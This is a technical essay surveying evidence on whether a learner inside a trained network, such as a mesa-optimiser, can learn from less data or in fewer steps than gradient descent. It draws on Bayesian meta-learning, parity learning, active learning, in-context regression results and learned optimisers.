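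The simulation's inner search is random, with no deliberation, and so is its outer search when it has no slope to follow. In the first generation, 1,000 organisms make nearly a million trials between them. Adding up the chances for every possible number of switches gives an expected 0.56 successful organisms, compared with 0.95 if evolution had made a million organisms with random fixed genes. A learning trial is therefore a little over half as effective as a new organism, roughly in line with Hinton and Nowlan's statement that it can be almost as helpful. Learning has the advantage because a trial takes far fewer resources than growing a new animal. If both took the same resources, this inner search would have no advantage in finding the target for the first time.

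The simulation also shows how good learning can reduce what the outer process stores. Hinton and Nowlan noted that there is little selection pressure to fix the last few switches genetically, because learning sets them almost at once. That explains why an organism might keep five learnable switches, but one with nine would still gain a lot by having fewer. The lack of mutation probably matters too, because a population that has lost the correct version of a gene can't get it back.

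Belew improved the inner search by adding a crude form of culture, in which the children of successful organisms guessed somewhat better than chance. The population found the solution sooner, but about 80% of its genes were switches and only 20% were correct. Adding a low rate of mutation restored the pressure to fix the genes. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (Keesing and Stork, 1990) reports a related effect in networks learning to recognise patterns. Genes improved fastest with a moderate amount of learning, and slowly with none or too much.

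Hinton and Nowlan also had to give their organisms the ability to recognise the working arrangement when they found it. Otherwise learning would have been useless, because an organism would have discarded the right answer and kept guessing. This ability is a minimal version of the selection that Byrnes thinks Pope left out. An inner learner needs some way to tell that it has improved, and in the simulation the programmers provided one.

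### What carries over to gradient descent

It isn't obvious which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Byrnes compares the human genome to the code engineers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training of a model. SGD then corresponds to learning in the brain, and evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few training settings. If that is the right comparison, human history is an example of a learning algorithm outrunning the process that designed it, but not of something inside a trained model outrunning SGD.

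Even if SGD does correspond to evolution, the inner learner has a much smaller advantage in number of steps than the brain has over evolution. Suppose a language model writes 100,000 words while working on a problem, each word counts as one inner update, and SGD then updates the weights once. On Pope's figures, a brain makes about 12,600 times that many updates per generation. Ordinary training text comes in shorter passages, so the inner learner makes even fewer updates for each SGD update. The inner learner and SGD are closer still in computation, since computing the gradients for a passage takes only about twice as much as running the model on it.

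SGD also gets more out of each update than evolution does, because it has a slope for every weight rather than just a score. Hinton and Nowlan said the Baldwin effect is of little interest where evolution already has good slopes to climb. Predicting text or video usually provides such slopes, because a slightly better prediction gets a slightly lower loss. Training is more like their simulation when a model receives only a pass or a fail at the end of a long task. If every attempt fails, the reward gives SGD no direction to follow, but a model that can search while it works might produce the first success for training to reinforce.

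The human case shows that a process without foresight can produce a learner that improves faster than the process itself. But it gives no reason to expect a learner inside an AI system to have the same lead over SGD, because much of the human lead came from evolution's slow updates and the number of things a brain can try in a lifetime. The inner learner would have far fewer steps, so it would have to compensate by learning more from each example than SGD does.

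## When does theory say a reasoner needs less data than gradient descent?

An inner learner could learn more from each example than SGD does by starting with better expectations, by using exact rules that gradients capture only imprecisely, or by choosing which examples to see. Learning theory has precise results about all three, but each result holds only under certain conditions.

### Expectations that fit the task

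A bag contains coins of every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, and every bias is equally common. Someone takes out a coin and tosses it, and it lands heads. The chance of heads on its next toss rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because a coin that favours heads was more likely to produce the first result. After $h$ heads in $t$ tosses, the chance is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. Statisticians call the assumption about the bag a prior and this way of updating it Bayesian inference.

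A one-weight model trained by SGD does much worse here. Suppose its weight is the log-odds of heads, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of heads to the chance of tails. The weight starts at 0, so the model first predicts 0.5. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result. After one head, the slope of the loss is −0.5, so a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.05 and the prediction to 0.512, less than a tenth of the way from 0.5 to 2/3.

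A step size of 1.39 would give the right prediction after the first toss but would be far too big by the hundredth. After 98 tosses with 49 heads, the right prediction is back at 0.5, and one more head should raise it only to 51/101, or 0.505. The model would jump to 0.667 again, because its weight stores the current estimate but not the number of tosses it is based on.

SGD reproduces the Bayesian prediction for this bag exactly if the weight is the probability of heads, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size after $t$ earlier tosses is $1/(t+3)$. But this schedule suits only this bag, so the update rule has to be fitted to each bag. If the bag holds only coins with a 20% or an 80% chance of heads, the right prediction after ten heads in a row is just under 0.8, while the schedule gives 0.917.

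*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how training can do this. The network has a memory, meaning that its activations carry information from one toss to the next. Each training round starts with a cleared memory and a new coin, and the network predicts each toss in turn. SGD adjusts the weights to reduce the loss over many rounds. Because the coin keeps changing, SGD can lower the loss only by finding weights that encode a good way of predicting the next toss from past ones.

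The best way is the Bayesian one. Let $x$ be a whole run of tosses, $Q$ the probabilities that any predictor gives to such runs, and $Q_B$ the probabilities from Bayesian inference with the right prior. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log Q(x)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log Q_B(x)] + D(Q_B \,\|\, Q)$$

The left side is the predictor's average loss over all the coins in the bag. The term $D(Q_B \| Q)$ measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the Bayesian ones, and it is never negative. So no learner has a lower average loss over the bag than the Bayesian predictor, and whenever SGD lowers the network's average loss, it brings the network closer to that predictor.

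Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 runs of ten coin tosses, a million tosses in total. After this training, the network could learn well from ten tosses. Its memory states formed a grid much like the one the formula implies, where heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to have a known best solution. Ten were prediction tasks. In the other four, the network repeatedly chose between two options with unknown payoffs, so it had to balance trying both against sticking with the one that seemed better. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the best solution. However, a network's memory could hold unnecessary distinctions, such as storing heads-tails-heads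 and tails-heads-heads as different states although both call for the same prediction.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, measured how much a prior that matches the data reduces loss. They trained one transformer on the two-coin bag and another on the bag with every bias, then tested both on the two coins. Over 256 tosses, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower, close to the theoretical 2.290. The difference is small, less than a hundredth of a bit per toss, because a coin has only one unknown number and any sensible learner soon estimates it well.

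A prior can save far more data when there is more to learn. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each of 64 symbols stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers change independently. A learner whose prior includes this structure has to estimate only two 8-by-8 tables of probabilities, with 128 entries in all, instead of a 64-by-64 table with 4,096. A small transformer trained on such sequences came close to the Bayesian predictor with that prior.

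### When the expectations are wrong

Feder and Urbanke then shuffled the 64 labels, so that symbols no longer stood for their old pairs. The transformer still treated the sequence as two independent streams. The theory predicted a permanent extra loss of 2.237 bits per symbol, compared with a predictor that knew the true probabilities. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's extra loss was 2.309 bits. Seeing more symbols would hardly reduce it, because no pair of 8-by-8 tables fits the shuffled sequence. A plain learner with the 4,096-entry table would start out worse but eventually overtake the transformer.

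Change over time causes a similar problem. The Bayesian formula for the first bag assumes that the coin stays the same. If someone swaps in a two-headed coin after 98 tosses with 49 heads, the formula predicts heads with probability only 0.545 after ten more heads. The log-odds model with the clumsy step size of 0.1 would have risen from 0.5 to 0.61. A network can learn to detect changes, but only if it was trained on coins that sometimes change.

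SGD can also replace a prior that no input can shift. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) took networks trained on coins of every bias and tried to adapt them to the two-coin bag. They first kept the weights fixed and searched for the best opening input, including artificial inputs that no real sequence of tosses could produce. None made the networks optimal. In theory, this is because evidence about a single coin narrows the range of plausible biases towards one value, whereas the two-coin bag requires the network to treat two separate values as plausible. Fine-tuning all the weights on 256,000 sequences of 50 tosses did work, but this was slow compared with how quickly the networks could learn about a single coin at runtime.

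The no-free-lunch theorem takes this dependence on expectations to its limit. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short version. Suppose every possible way of assigning labels to inputs is equally likely, and there are $|Y|$ possible labels. Then every learner has the same expected error rate on inputs outside its training data:

$$\frac{|Y|-1}{|Y|}$$

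With three-bit inputs and two labels, for example, there are eight inputs and 256 possible labellings. Once a learner knows seven of the labels, two equally likely labellings remain, differing only in the eighth label. Reasoning and guessing therefore both predict that label correctly half the time. In such a world, as Lattimore and Hutter put it, a thousand years of blue skies would be no evidence about the colour of tomorrow's sky.

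Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that real datasets compress well, while almost all random data is incompressible. Fewer than one in 500 random strings can be shortened by even ten bits. They also found that language models are biased towards simple number sequences, even before training. This makes the theorem less of an obstacle to learning in general, but it doesn't give the inner learner an advantage, because networks trained by SGD already lean towards simple rules. To do better from the same data, a reasoner needs expectations that fit the task more closely than a general bias towards simplicity.

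### Exact reasoning about structure

Some rules are easy to work out by reasoning but very hard to learn by following gradients. The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of $n$ bits, and its label is 1 if the bits in a hidden subset of positions add up to an odd number and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find the subset.

Suppose there are three bits, and the examples are 110→1, 011→1 and 111→0. Write $s_1 = 1$ if the first bit is in the subset and $s_1 = 0$ if it isn't, and the same for the others. Each example becomes an equation in which only odd and even matter:

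$$s_1 + s_2 = 1, \qquad s_2 + s_3 = 1, \qquad s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$$

The first and third equations differ only by $s_3$, and one total is odd while the other is even, so $s_3 = 1$. The second equation then gives $s_2 = 0$, and the first gives $s_1 = 1$, so the subset is bits 1 and 3.

This method is Gaussian elimination, and it works for any number of bits. Each new example that doesn't follow from the earlier ones halves the number of subsets still possible. With 100 bits there are about $10^{30}$ subsets, yet 102 random examples are enough on average.

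Gradients give almost no help, because a guess that is nearly right does no better than one that is completely wrong. If the answer is bits 1 and 3, every wrong subset, such as "bit 1" or "bits 1, 2 and 3", gives the right label for exactly four of the eight inputs. Similarly, in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a network with 19 of its 20 connections correct did no better than one with none correct. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) describes an earlier proof that the average gradient of a network's loss is almost the same whichever parity is the target.

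Computer scientists make this precise with a model called statistical-query learning. The learner asks for the average of some quantity over the data, such as how often the label matches the seventh bit, and receives an answer that may be off by a small tolerance $\tau$. It never sees individual examples. Different parities are uncorrelated, so one query can detect a signal larger than $\tau$ from at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. With 100 bits and a tolerance of one in a thousand, each query tests at most a million of the $10^{30}$ subsets. Finding the right one could take about $10^{24}$ queries, and the number doubles with each extra bit. SGD resembles this learner because each update uses a gradient averaged over a batch.

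Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, turned the idea into a bound on examples for one kind of SGD, which updates one weight at a time using gradients rounded to $b$ bits. To learn a parity of $k$ bits hidden among $n$, it needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\binom{n}{k}}}{2^b}$$

fresh examples. For ten bits hidden among 100, there are about 17 trillion subsets, and the square root of that is 4.2 million. The bound is less impressive than it looks, because precision weakens it so quickly. Leaving aside constant factors, it requires about 16,000 examples with 8-bit gradients but only about 63 with 16-bit gradients.

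Singhal and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that SGD has trouble with this task. They trained a language model with 75 million weights from scratch on 100,000 labelled examples of the parity of ten bits out of 100. It fitted the training examples perfectly but scored 50.7% on new ones, about the same as guessing. They then gave 100 labelled examples to GPT-5-Thinking, a reasoning model that could write and run code. It proposed up to five programs, and they used another 100 examples to choose which to keep. The chosen program was right on all 10,000 test inputs. The same method scored 50.4% when the model couldn't run code.

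GPT-5-Thinking started with an advantage over the other model because it had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which probably included descriptions of elimination. Its success therefore also depended on a prior that suited the task. But pretraining alone wasn't enough, because smaller pretrained models that Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned on the same 200 examples stayed near chance. Reasoning also doesn't find every short rule. GPT-5-Thinking with code scored 50.1% when the labels depended on SHA-256, a cryptographic function that thoroughly scrambles its input.

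### Noise and precision

Elimination needs clean data. Suppose the third label in the small example is wrong, so the learner receives 111→1. The same steps now give bit 2 alone, which fits all three examples but is right on only half of all inputs.

With more data, a learner could pick 100 examples at random, solve them, check the answer against the rest and try again if it fails. This works only when a batch happens to contain no errors:

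| Labels that are wrong | Chance that 100 are all right | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.6% | 170 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 38,000 |
| 20% | 0.00000002% | 5 billion |

Cleverer methods exist, but none removes the difficulty. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that with even slight noise, every method needs a number of steps that grows roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$. A learner with unlimited time could still find the subset from few examples, but in practice noise takes away much of the reasoner's advantage. The same paper found that SGD learns parities with small subsets in close to this minimum number of steps. None of a million trials succeeded near the start, as some would have if SGD had been guessing at random.

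The lower bound for gradient methods also doesn't cover every form of SGD. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath et al., 2021) proves that what SGD can learn depends on the batch size $b$ and the rounding error $\rho$ in its gradients. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, SGD is no more powerful than a statistical-query learner. If $b\rho$ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate any method that learns from individual examples, including elimination.

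One example changes the average over a batch of 1,000 by about a thousandth. Coarse rounding erases that change, but 13 bits of precision preserve the information about individual examples, and suitable calculations can recover it. So in principle, SGD can learn parity from few examples without unusual precision.

However, the proof uses a network built for the purpose. Its gradients deliver the information that the imitated method needs, and its weights hold that method's working memory. We should not expect an ordinary network to behave like this. The result does show that the important difference is between methods that can use individual examples exactly and methods that only get imprecise averages, rather than between training and runtime. An inner learner that ran ordinary gradient descent on its activations could therefore be just as bad at learning parity as the SGD that trained it.

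### Choosing the data

A learner that can choose its examples may need far fewer of them than one given random examples. Suppose a material breaks above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within one degree. Testing at 500 shows which half it is in, testing the middle of that half narrows it to a quarter, and ten tests narrow it to less than a degree. If the engineer tests at random temperatures instead, then after 1,000 tests the gap between the highest temperature the material survived and the lowest at which it broke is still about two degrees on average.

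In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. Finding a threshold with error $\varepsilon$ generally takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels when examples are drawn at random, but only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the learner chooses them (*Interactive Machine Learning*, 2025). For an error of one in a million, that is about a million labels compared with about 20.

*Activized Learning* (2011) shows that choosing the data can always reduce the number of labels a passive method needs, but the saving may be small. Savings as large as in the threshold example mostly require simple rules and mild noise. If one test in ten gives the wrong result at random, the engineer can run each test five times and use the majority result. With fifty tests, the engineer then finds the right degree about 92% of the time. But if results become more random near the threshold, each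 step needs more repetitions than the one before.

Even a slightly more complicated rule can spoil the saving. Suppose the material breaks only within a band one degree wide. Most tests reveal almost nothing, and the engineer may need about 1,000 of them to hit the band. Ten more tests at each edge would then locate that edge to within a thousandth of a degree. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) considers a different kind of question, in which the learner proposes a rule and receives a counterexample. If the engineer proposed "it never breaks", the first counterexample would be a temperature inside the band. So the saving depends on which kinds of question the learner can get answered, as well as on how well it reasons.

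Choosing inputs also helps with parity, though in a different way. A learner could ask for the label of the input with only the first bit switched on, which would show whether that bit is in the subset. It would still need 100 questions for 100 bits, since each answer gives only one bit of information, but it could deal with noise by repeating questions. If 10% of answers are wrong at random, asking about each bit 11 times and taking the majority answer recovers the whole subset with 97% probability, using 1,100 labels.

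None of this is available to a passive predictor such as Ruthenis's surveillance model. It can choose which frames to analyse more closely, which may save computation but adds no data. For example, a reader given 1,000 random test results sorted by temperature can find the threshold by checking about ten of them, but the two-degree gap remains. A model with tools can run experiments, but a gradient-trained system can also benefit if engineers or a separate program use the partly trained model to choose which examples to label next. Active choice is therefore an advantage over ordinary SGD on a fixed dataset, but not over every learner that uses gradients.

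### SGD has to find the inner algorithm

SGD can fail to produce an inner learner even when a good method exists and would fit in the network. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) describes transformers trained to learn various kinds of rule from examples in their input. They succeeded with several kinds but did no better than chance on parity, even when the rule depended on only two hidden bits out of ten. There are just 45 such pairs, and the input contained more than 100 examples. Ordinary networks trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples learned the individual parity rules almost perfectly.

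Training data that shows intermediate steps can make a procedure easier to learn. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), transformers learned to compute whether the sum of a fixed, hidden set of bits is odd or even (their parity). They needed fewer examples when the training data included the running total after each hidden bit. Each step then involves only one unknown bit, so with 100 bits there are at most 100 possibilities to tell apart at each step, instead of trillions of subsets. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable guarantee for learning parity with such steps and a much weaker one without them.

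Revealing only part of the answer also helps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that a standard network needs at least on the order of $n^{k-1}$ gradient steps to learn the parity of $k$ out of $n$ bits. For three bits out of 100, that is about 10,000 steps. If the training data reveals one of the three, only two remain to be found, and the estimate falls to about 100 steps. Video of people walking through a building contains no such hints about how to reason, so SGD would have to find the reasoning procedure from prediction errors alone.

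## Do trained networks contain optimisers that beat gradient descent?

SGD finds inner learning procedures when the problem is simple enough. The best-studied problem is linear regression. Statisticians already know the best methods for it, so researchers can compare a network's answers with those of each method. Some trained networks solve it in far fewer steps than gradient descent.

### One gradient step in one attention layer

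Suppose a network's input contains solved pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a new $x_q$ without its answer. An inner model with weights $w$ would predict $w \cdot x$, and its loss would be half the sum of its squared errors on the solved pairs. If $w$ starts at zero, the gradient is $-\sum_i y_i x_i$, so one step of size $\eta$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$. The prediction for the new input is then

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_q)$$

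An attention layer can compute this sum. It compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position, multiplies each match score by that position's "value", and adds up the results. If $x_q$ is the query, the $x_i$ are the keys and the $y_i$ are the values, the output is the gradient-descent prediction. This is exact for linear attention, which leaves out the softmax step that normally turns the scores into positive weights adding up to 1.

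In the earlier puzzle, "2 goes to 6, 1 goes to 3", suppose the new number is 5. With a step size of 0.2, the layer computes 0.2 × (6 × 10 + 3 × 5) = 15, which is right. But 0.2 works only because the squares of the two inputs add up to 5. If the pairs are "3 goes to 9, 1 goes to 3", the squares add up to 10 and the same layer outputs 30 instead of 15. A layer with a fixed step size therefore works well only on inputs of about the size it is set for.

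Von Oswald and colleagues published this construction in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, and reported that transformers trained on regression problems behaved much like it. Those transformers were trained on sets of inputs paired with their answers, which more or less forced them to learn how to learn. Language models are trained only to predict what comes next, without such exercises.

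### What training builds

In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. The item after $s_t$ was $Ws_t$ plus some noise, where $W$ was a matrix hidden from the network. Every sequence had a new random $W$, so storing one in the network's weights would not help. Some versions of the task also hid part of each item or added a nonlinear step.

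Here the inner model is a matrix $\Phi$ that predicts each item from the one before. Starting from $\Phi_0$, one linear attention layer can output

$$(\Phi_0 - \eta \nabla L_t(\Phi_0))\, s_t$$

where $L_t$ is the inner model's squared error on the sequence so far. This needs the current item and the previous one side by side at each position, and the trained networks arranged that for themselves. From the output of the first layer, a simple linear decoder could recover the previous item almost perfectly. When part of each item was hidden, the first layer also kept items from further back, which the theory says a good predictor would need.

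The clearest evidence comes from networks with a single linear attention layer. Their trained weights had almost exactly the pattern the formula requires, and their loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting point. In six-layer networks, replacing the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 numbers barely changed the loss.

The deeper networks did something better than repeat the same gradient step. Their behaviour fitted a method that uses most layers to rescale the inputs, so that a single gradient step at the end lands close to the best answer. As the input got longer, the predictions of standard seven-layer transformers improved almost exactly as much as those from seven steps of this method. Von Oswald and colleagues had tuned the method to predict as well as possible, not to imitate the transformers, so the agreement is stronger evidence than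 a fitted curve would be.

A match in error is still weaker evidence than reading the weights, because two different algorithms can make equally large errors. Von Oswald and colleagues also showed that decoders could recover the rescaled inputs more accurately from later layers, but this shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. They describe the result as a toy model of mesa-optimisation, and their sequences of random vectors are very different from text or video.

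Von Oswald and colleagues also gave the same networks ordinary regression tasks. The error fell as the examples accumulated, but the networks did worse than a standard regression method designed for such tasks. In training, they had learned to pair every two neighbouring items, so they also paired the answer to one example with the question of the next. Training a separator to go between the examples reduced the problem.

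### When training converges to a gradient step

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves when training makes one linear attention layer converge to one step of gradient descent. In the sequences it studies, every step multiplies each coordinate by an unknown factor of size 1, so a coordinate's size never changes. The layer converges this way if its initial weights have a suitable diagonal pattern and the coordinates of the first item are independent, average zero and have finite higher moments. In simulations with ordinary random initial weights, the trained layers made equally good predictions.

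But the resulting optimiser can be very poor. If the first item comes from a normal distribution, the layer's prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, even when the input is very long. This happens because the step size is fixed. In this set-up, one step returns the right answer multiplied by the step size and by the square of the first item's coordinate. Large coordinates produce the largest squared errors, so training settles on a step size that is exactly right for a coordinate about 2.2 standard deviations from zero, but much too small for most coordinates. The layer predicts perfectly if the first item has only one non-zero coordinate and its size is the same in every sequence, because one step size then suits them all.

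Zheng and colleagues also proved that training does not produce plain gradient descent if the first item is always a list of ones. In their simulation, it produced something closer to the version that rescales its inputs.

An optimiser inside a network can therefore be worse than gradient descent. Gradient descent can keep taking steps on the same sequence until the error is tiny, but this layer takes only one. To beat gradient descent, a network has to make better use of each layer.

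### Methods that need fewer steps

Gradient descent is slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(100a^2 + b^2)$, which has curvature 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 100, is called the condition number. A step of size $\alpha$ multiplies $a$ by $1 - 100\alpha$ and $b$ by $1 - \alpha$. If $\alpha$ is above 0.02, $a$ overshoots further each time, so progress along $b$ has to be slow. The best choice is $\alpha = 2/101$, which shrinks both errors to 99/101 of their previous size at each step, a reduction of about 2%. Cutting the error a thousandfold takes about 345 steps.

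Newton's method is a second-order method, meaning it uses curvature as well as slope. It divides the slope in each direction by the curvature in that direction, so it subtracts $100a/100$ from $a$ and $b/1$ from $b$, and reaches the bottom in one step. With many weights, the curvatures form a matrix that the method has to invert.

An attention layer can multiply and add but cannot easily invert a matrix. A variant called Iterative Newton gets round this by improving a guess $M$ at the inverse of the matrix $S$:

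$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k$$

In the puzzle with pairs "2 goes to 6, 1 goes to 3", $S$ is the single number 5, and its inverse, 0.2, is the right step size. Starting from a guess of 0.1, the formula gives 0.15, 0.1875, 0.1992 and 0.199997, squaring the relative error each round. For the pairs where $S$ is 10, the same formula approaches 0.1, so a network that could run it would no longer depend on a fixed step size.

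Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, found signs of such a method in 12-layer transformers. Each regression problem had 20 unknown weights and up to 40 examples. To track the calculation, the researchers trained a separate output stage for each layer and compared its errors with those of known methods. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer made about as much progress as three rounds of Iterative Newton. Gradient descent needed exponentially more steps to match successive layers, and hundreds of steps to match the progress made by some single layers.

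When the test was repeated on inputs with a condition number of 100, the transformer did about as well as 21 rounds of Iterative Newton. Gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, and a 12-layer network has no room for that many ordinary gradient steps. The number is higher than 345 partly because a small random sample is usually more lopsided than the distribution it comes from.

Which algorithm the network runs is less certain. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ rounds of Iterative Newton in $k + 8$ layers, but 21 rounds would take 29 layers under that construction, and the network they tested had 12. BFGS, a different second-order method, also matched the layers at a steady rate. They therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method.

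Later work narrowed the contrast with gradient descent. Fu and colleagues added a note that Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) had found a variant of gradient descent that implicitly approximates the inverse and converges as fast as Iterative Newton. The rescaling that von Oswald and colleagues found is similar. So Fu's and von Oswald's groups disagree more about what to call the method than about how fast it is. Both describe networks that correct for curvature, which plain gradient descent does not do.

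Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, proved that a simplified transformer trained to copy gradient descent can go beyond it with further training. The transformer writes out its current estimate of the regression weights and reads it back before making the next one. They first trained it to copy gradient descent step by step, then trained it on the true weights instead, letting it build on its own earlier estimates.

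The transformer learned to approximate the Heavy-Ball method without being shown it. This method adds a share of the previous move, called momentum, to each new move. In the example with a condition number of 100, momentum cuts the 345 steps to a few dozen. The proof assumes specially prepared initial weights and a partly frozen network, and it covers only very large regression problems. The method was also not new, as engineers have long used momentum in training.

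A network can also differ from its teacher because it cannot copy the teacher exactly. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a layer trained to imitate gradient descent on a classification problem. No setting of the layer could reproduce gradient descent exactly, so it learned normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient before each step.

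### Fewer steps on a much smaller problem

None of these experiments compares an inner optimiser with the training that produced it. Fu and colleagues' transformer outperforms a separate gradient descent program, which they ran on the 20 unknown weights of each regression problem. The training run solved a different problem, finding the millions of weights that make a transformer good at regression.

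An inner optimiser can use methods that are impractical at SGD's scale because it has far fewer values to optimise. Newton's method, for example, uses a curvature matrix that has 400 entries for the small problem's 20 unknowns, but a trillion for a network with a million weights and $10^{18}$ for one with a billion. The loss of a large network also isn't quadratic, so even an exact Newton step would not reach the minimum.

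Needing fewer steps also doesn't mean needing fewer examples. On a regression problem with clean data, gradient descent and Newton's method reach the same answer, just as SGD and algebra did in the one-weight problem. Newton's method gets there with less computation, and in particular with fewer sequential steps. That matters a lot in a network with 12 layers, but much less in a program that can run 2,000 steps in a fraction of a second.

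As with the coin tosses, a learner whose expectations fit the task can get a better answer from the same examples. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning* (2024) gives an example where only a few of the inputs matter. The trained transformers appeared to reweight the inputs in their first layer, then run something like gradient descent on the result in later layers. In theory, this procedure predicts new cases better than plain gradient descent or ridge regression, a standard method that favours small weights. The advantage comes from training on many problems in which most inputs were irrelevant.

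Claim (a), that an inner optimiser infers more from its input than SGD would, therefore has some support on small synthetic problems. These results don't support claim (b), because all these networks lose their regression weights when the input ends. Researchers also dispute whether large language models learn from their input in this way.

### Layers with an optimiser built in

Instead of waiting for training to produce an inner optimiser, engineers can design one into the network. Several recent alternatives to standard attention keep a small linear model in their activations and update it as each new item arrives. They differ mainly in how well they fit that model:

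| Layer | How it updates its inner model |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | One gradient step that strengthens the latest association, without checking the error |
| DeltaNet | One gradient step on the squared error for the latest item |
| Titans | Gradient steps with momentum on small batches of items |
| Longhorn | Minimises a loss on the latest item only |
| Atlas | Optimises over a sliding window of recent items |
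| Mesa layer | Finds the best fit to everything so far |

von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models around the Mesa layer. For each new item, the layer runs an iterative solver until it has the best linear fit to the whole input, with older items counting for less. This is as far as an inner optimiser of this kind can go, since no other method could fit the same linear model better. It therefore gives a good test of how much a perfect inner optimiser is worth.

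The models each had a billion weights and were trained on 50 billion pieces of text. They differed only in layer type and in learning rate, which was tuned separately for each model. They were compared on perplexity, where 10 means that a model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Gated DeltaNet, a version of DeltaNet that can also forget old items, takes a single gradient step per item. On government reports, it scored 9.88, compared with 9.80 for the MesaNet and 9.69 for the standard transformer.

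Replacing one gradient step with an exact solution improved perplexity by less than 1%. Forgetting made a much bigger difference. An exact fit to a long text is of little use if the earlier parts no longer apply. An earlier Mesa layer, which also solved its inner problem exactly but could not be trained with forgetting, had about 23% worse perplexity on the main text dataset.

The gains were larger on tasks that require finding a fact in the input. MesaNet scored 41.8% on these, compared with 39.5% for Gated DeltaNet and 52.3% for the transformer. A transformer keeps every earlier item available, while MesaNet and Gated DeltaNet compress them into a memory of fixed size. MesaNet beat the transformer at unscrambling words after 100 examples, scoring 10.1% to the transformer's 7.0%. It also predicted better than the transformer near the start of a text, but worse further on.

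The solver needs extra computation at runtime, which *MesaNet* describes as the design's biggest shortcoming. Each round takes about as much computation as a whole linear attention layer, and the main experiments used 30 rounds. Stopping once the answer was accurate enough reduced the average to about nine rounds with no loss in performance.

SGD still does most of the learning in these models. It determines the inner model's inputs and prediction targets, and it trains all the other layers. Engineers built in the solver, so its success is little evidence about whether training would have found one. *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) proposes another such design, an attention layer based on Newton's method, but the relevant matrix has no inverse, so the layer uses an approximation.

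### Learned optimisers that train other networks

A learned optimiser can also replace part of SGD. Engineers train a small network to turn gradients into weight updates, then use it to train other networks. This optimiser sits outside the model being trained, and its updates stay in that model's weights, so it avoids the problem of forgetting.

The best-known early attempt at a general version was VeLO (2022). *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that training VeLO took 4,000 months of computing on Google's TPU chips, about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3. VeLO outperformed Adam, the usual refinement of SGD, on a wide range of tasks, but its advantage did not extend to models with more than about 600 million weights.

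Moudgil and colleagues trained an optimiser, Celo2, in 4.5 hours on a single type of graphics chip, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Its training took roughly 650,000 times fewer chip-hours than VeLO's, although the chips differ. Celo2 is a tiny network with eight units per layer that reads the recent gradients for a weight and proposes a change. Further steps standardise the size of the changes and stop a few directions from dominating them. This optimiser too came from blind search, in which an evolutionary method set Celo2's weights by trying out small variations.

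Celo2 worked on tasks about a million times larger than those it was trained on. When Moudgil and colleagues used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, it reached a lower loss than a well-tuned AdamW, the version of Adam that most laboratories use as a baseline. On a large image-recognition task, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. In three Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW. It needs memory about five times the size of the model, compared with three times for Adam, and a training step takes about 1.3 times as long.

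During Celo2's training, Moudgil and colleagues randomly rescaled the weights of the practice networks to imitate a wider range of tasks. When a simpler version of Celo2 was used to train a small language model, this rescaling lowered the final loss from 4.42 to 3.81.

People also designed much of what makes Celo2 good. Its method for evening out the directions comes from Muon, a hand-designed optimiser, and people still have to choose the step size. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in replacing momentum with the learned rule. They describe the two as competitive, so the learned rule had at most a modest advantage in that comparison.

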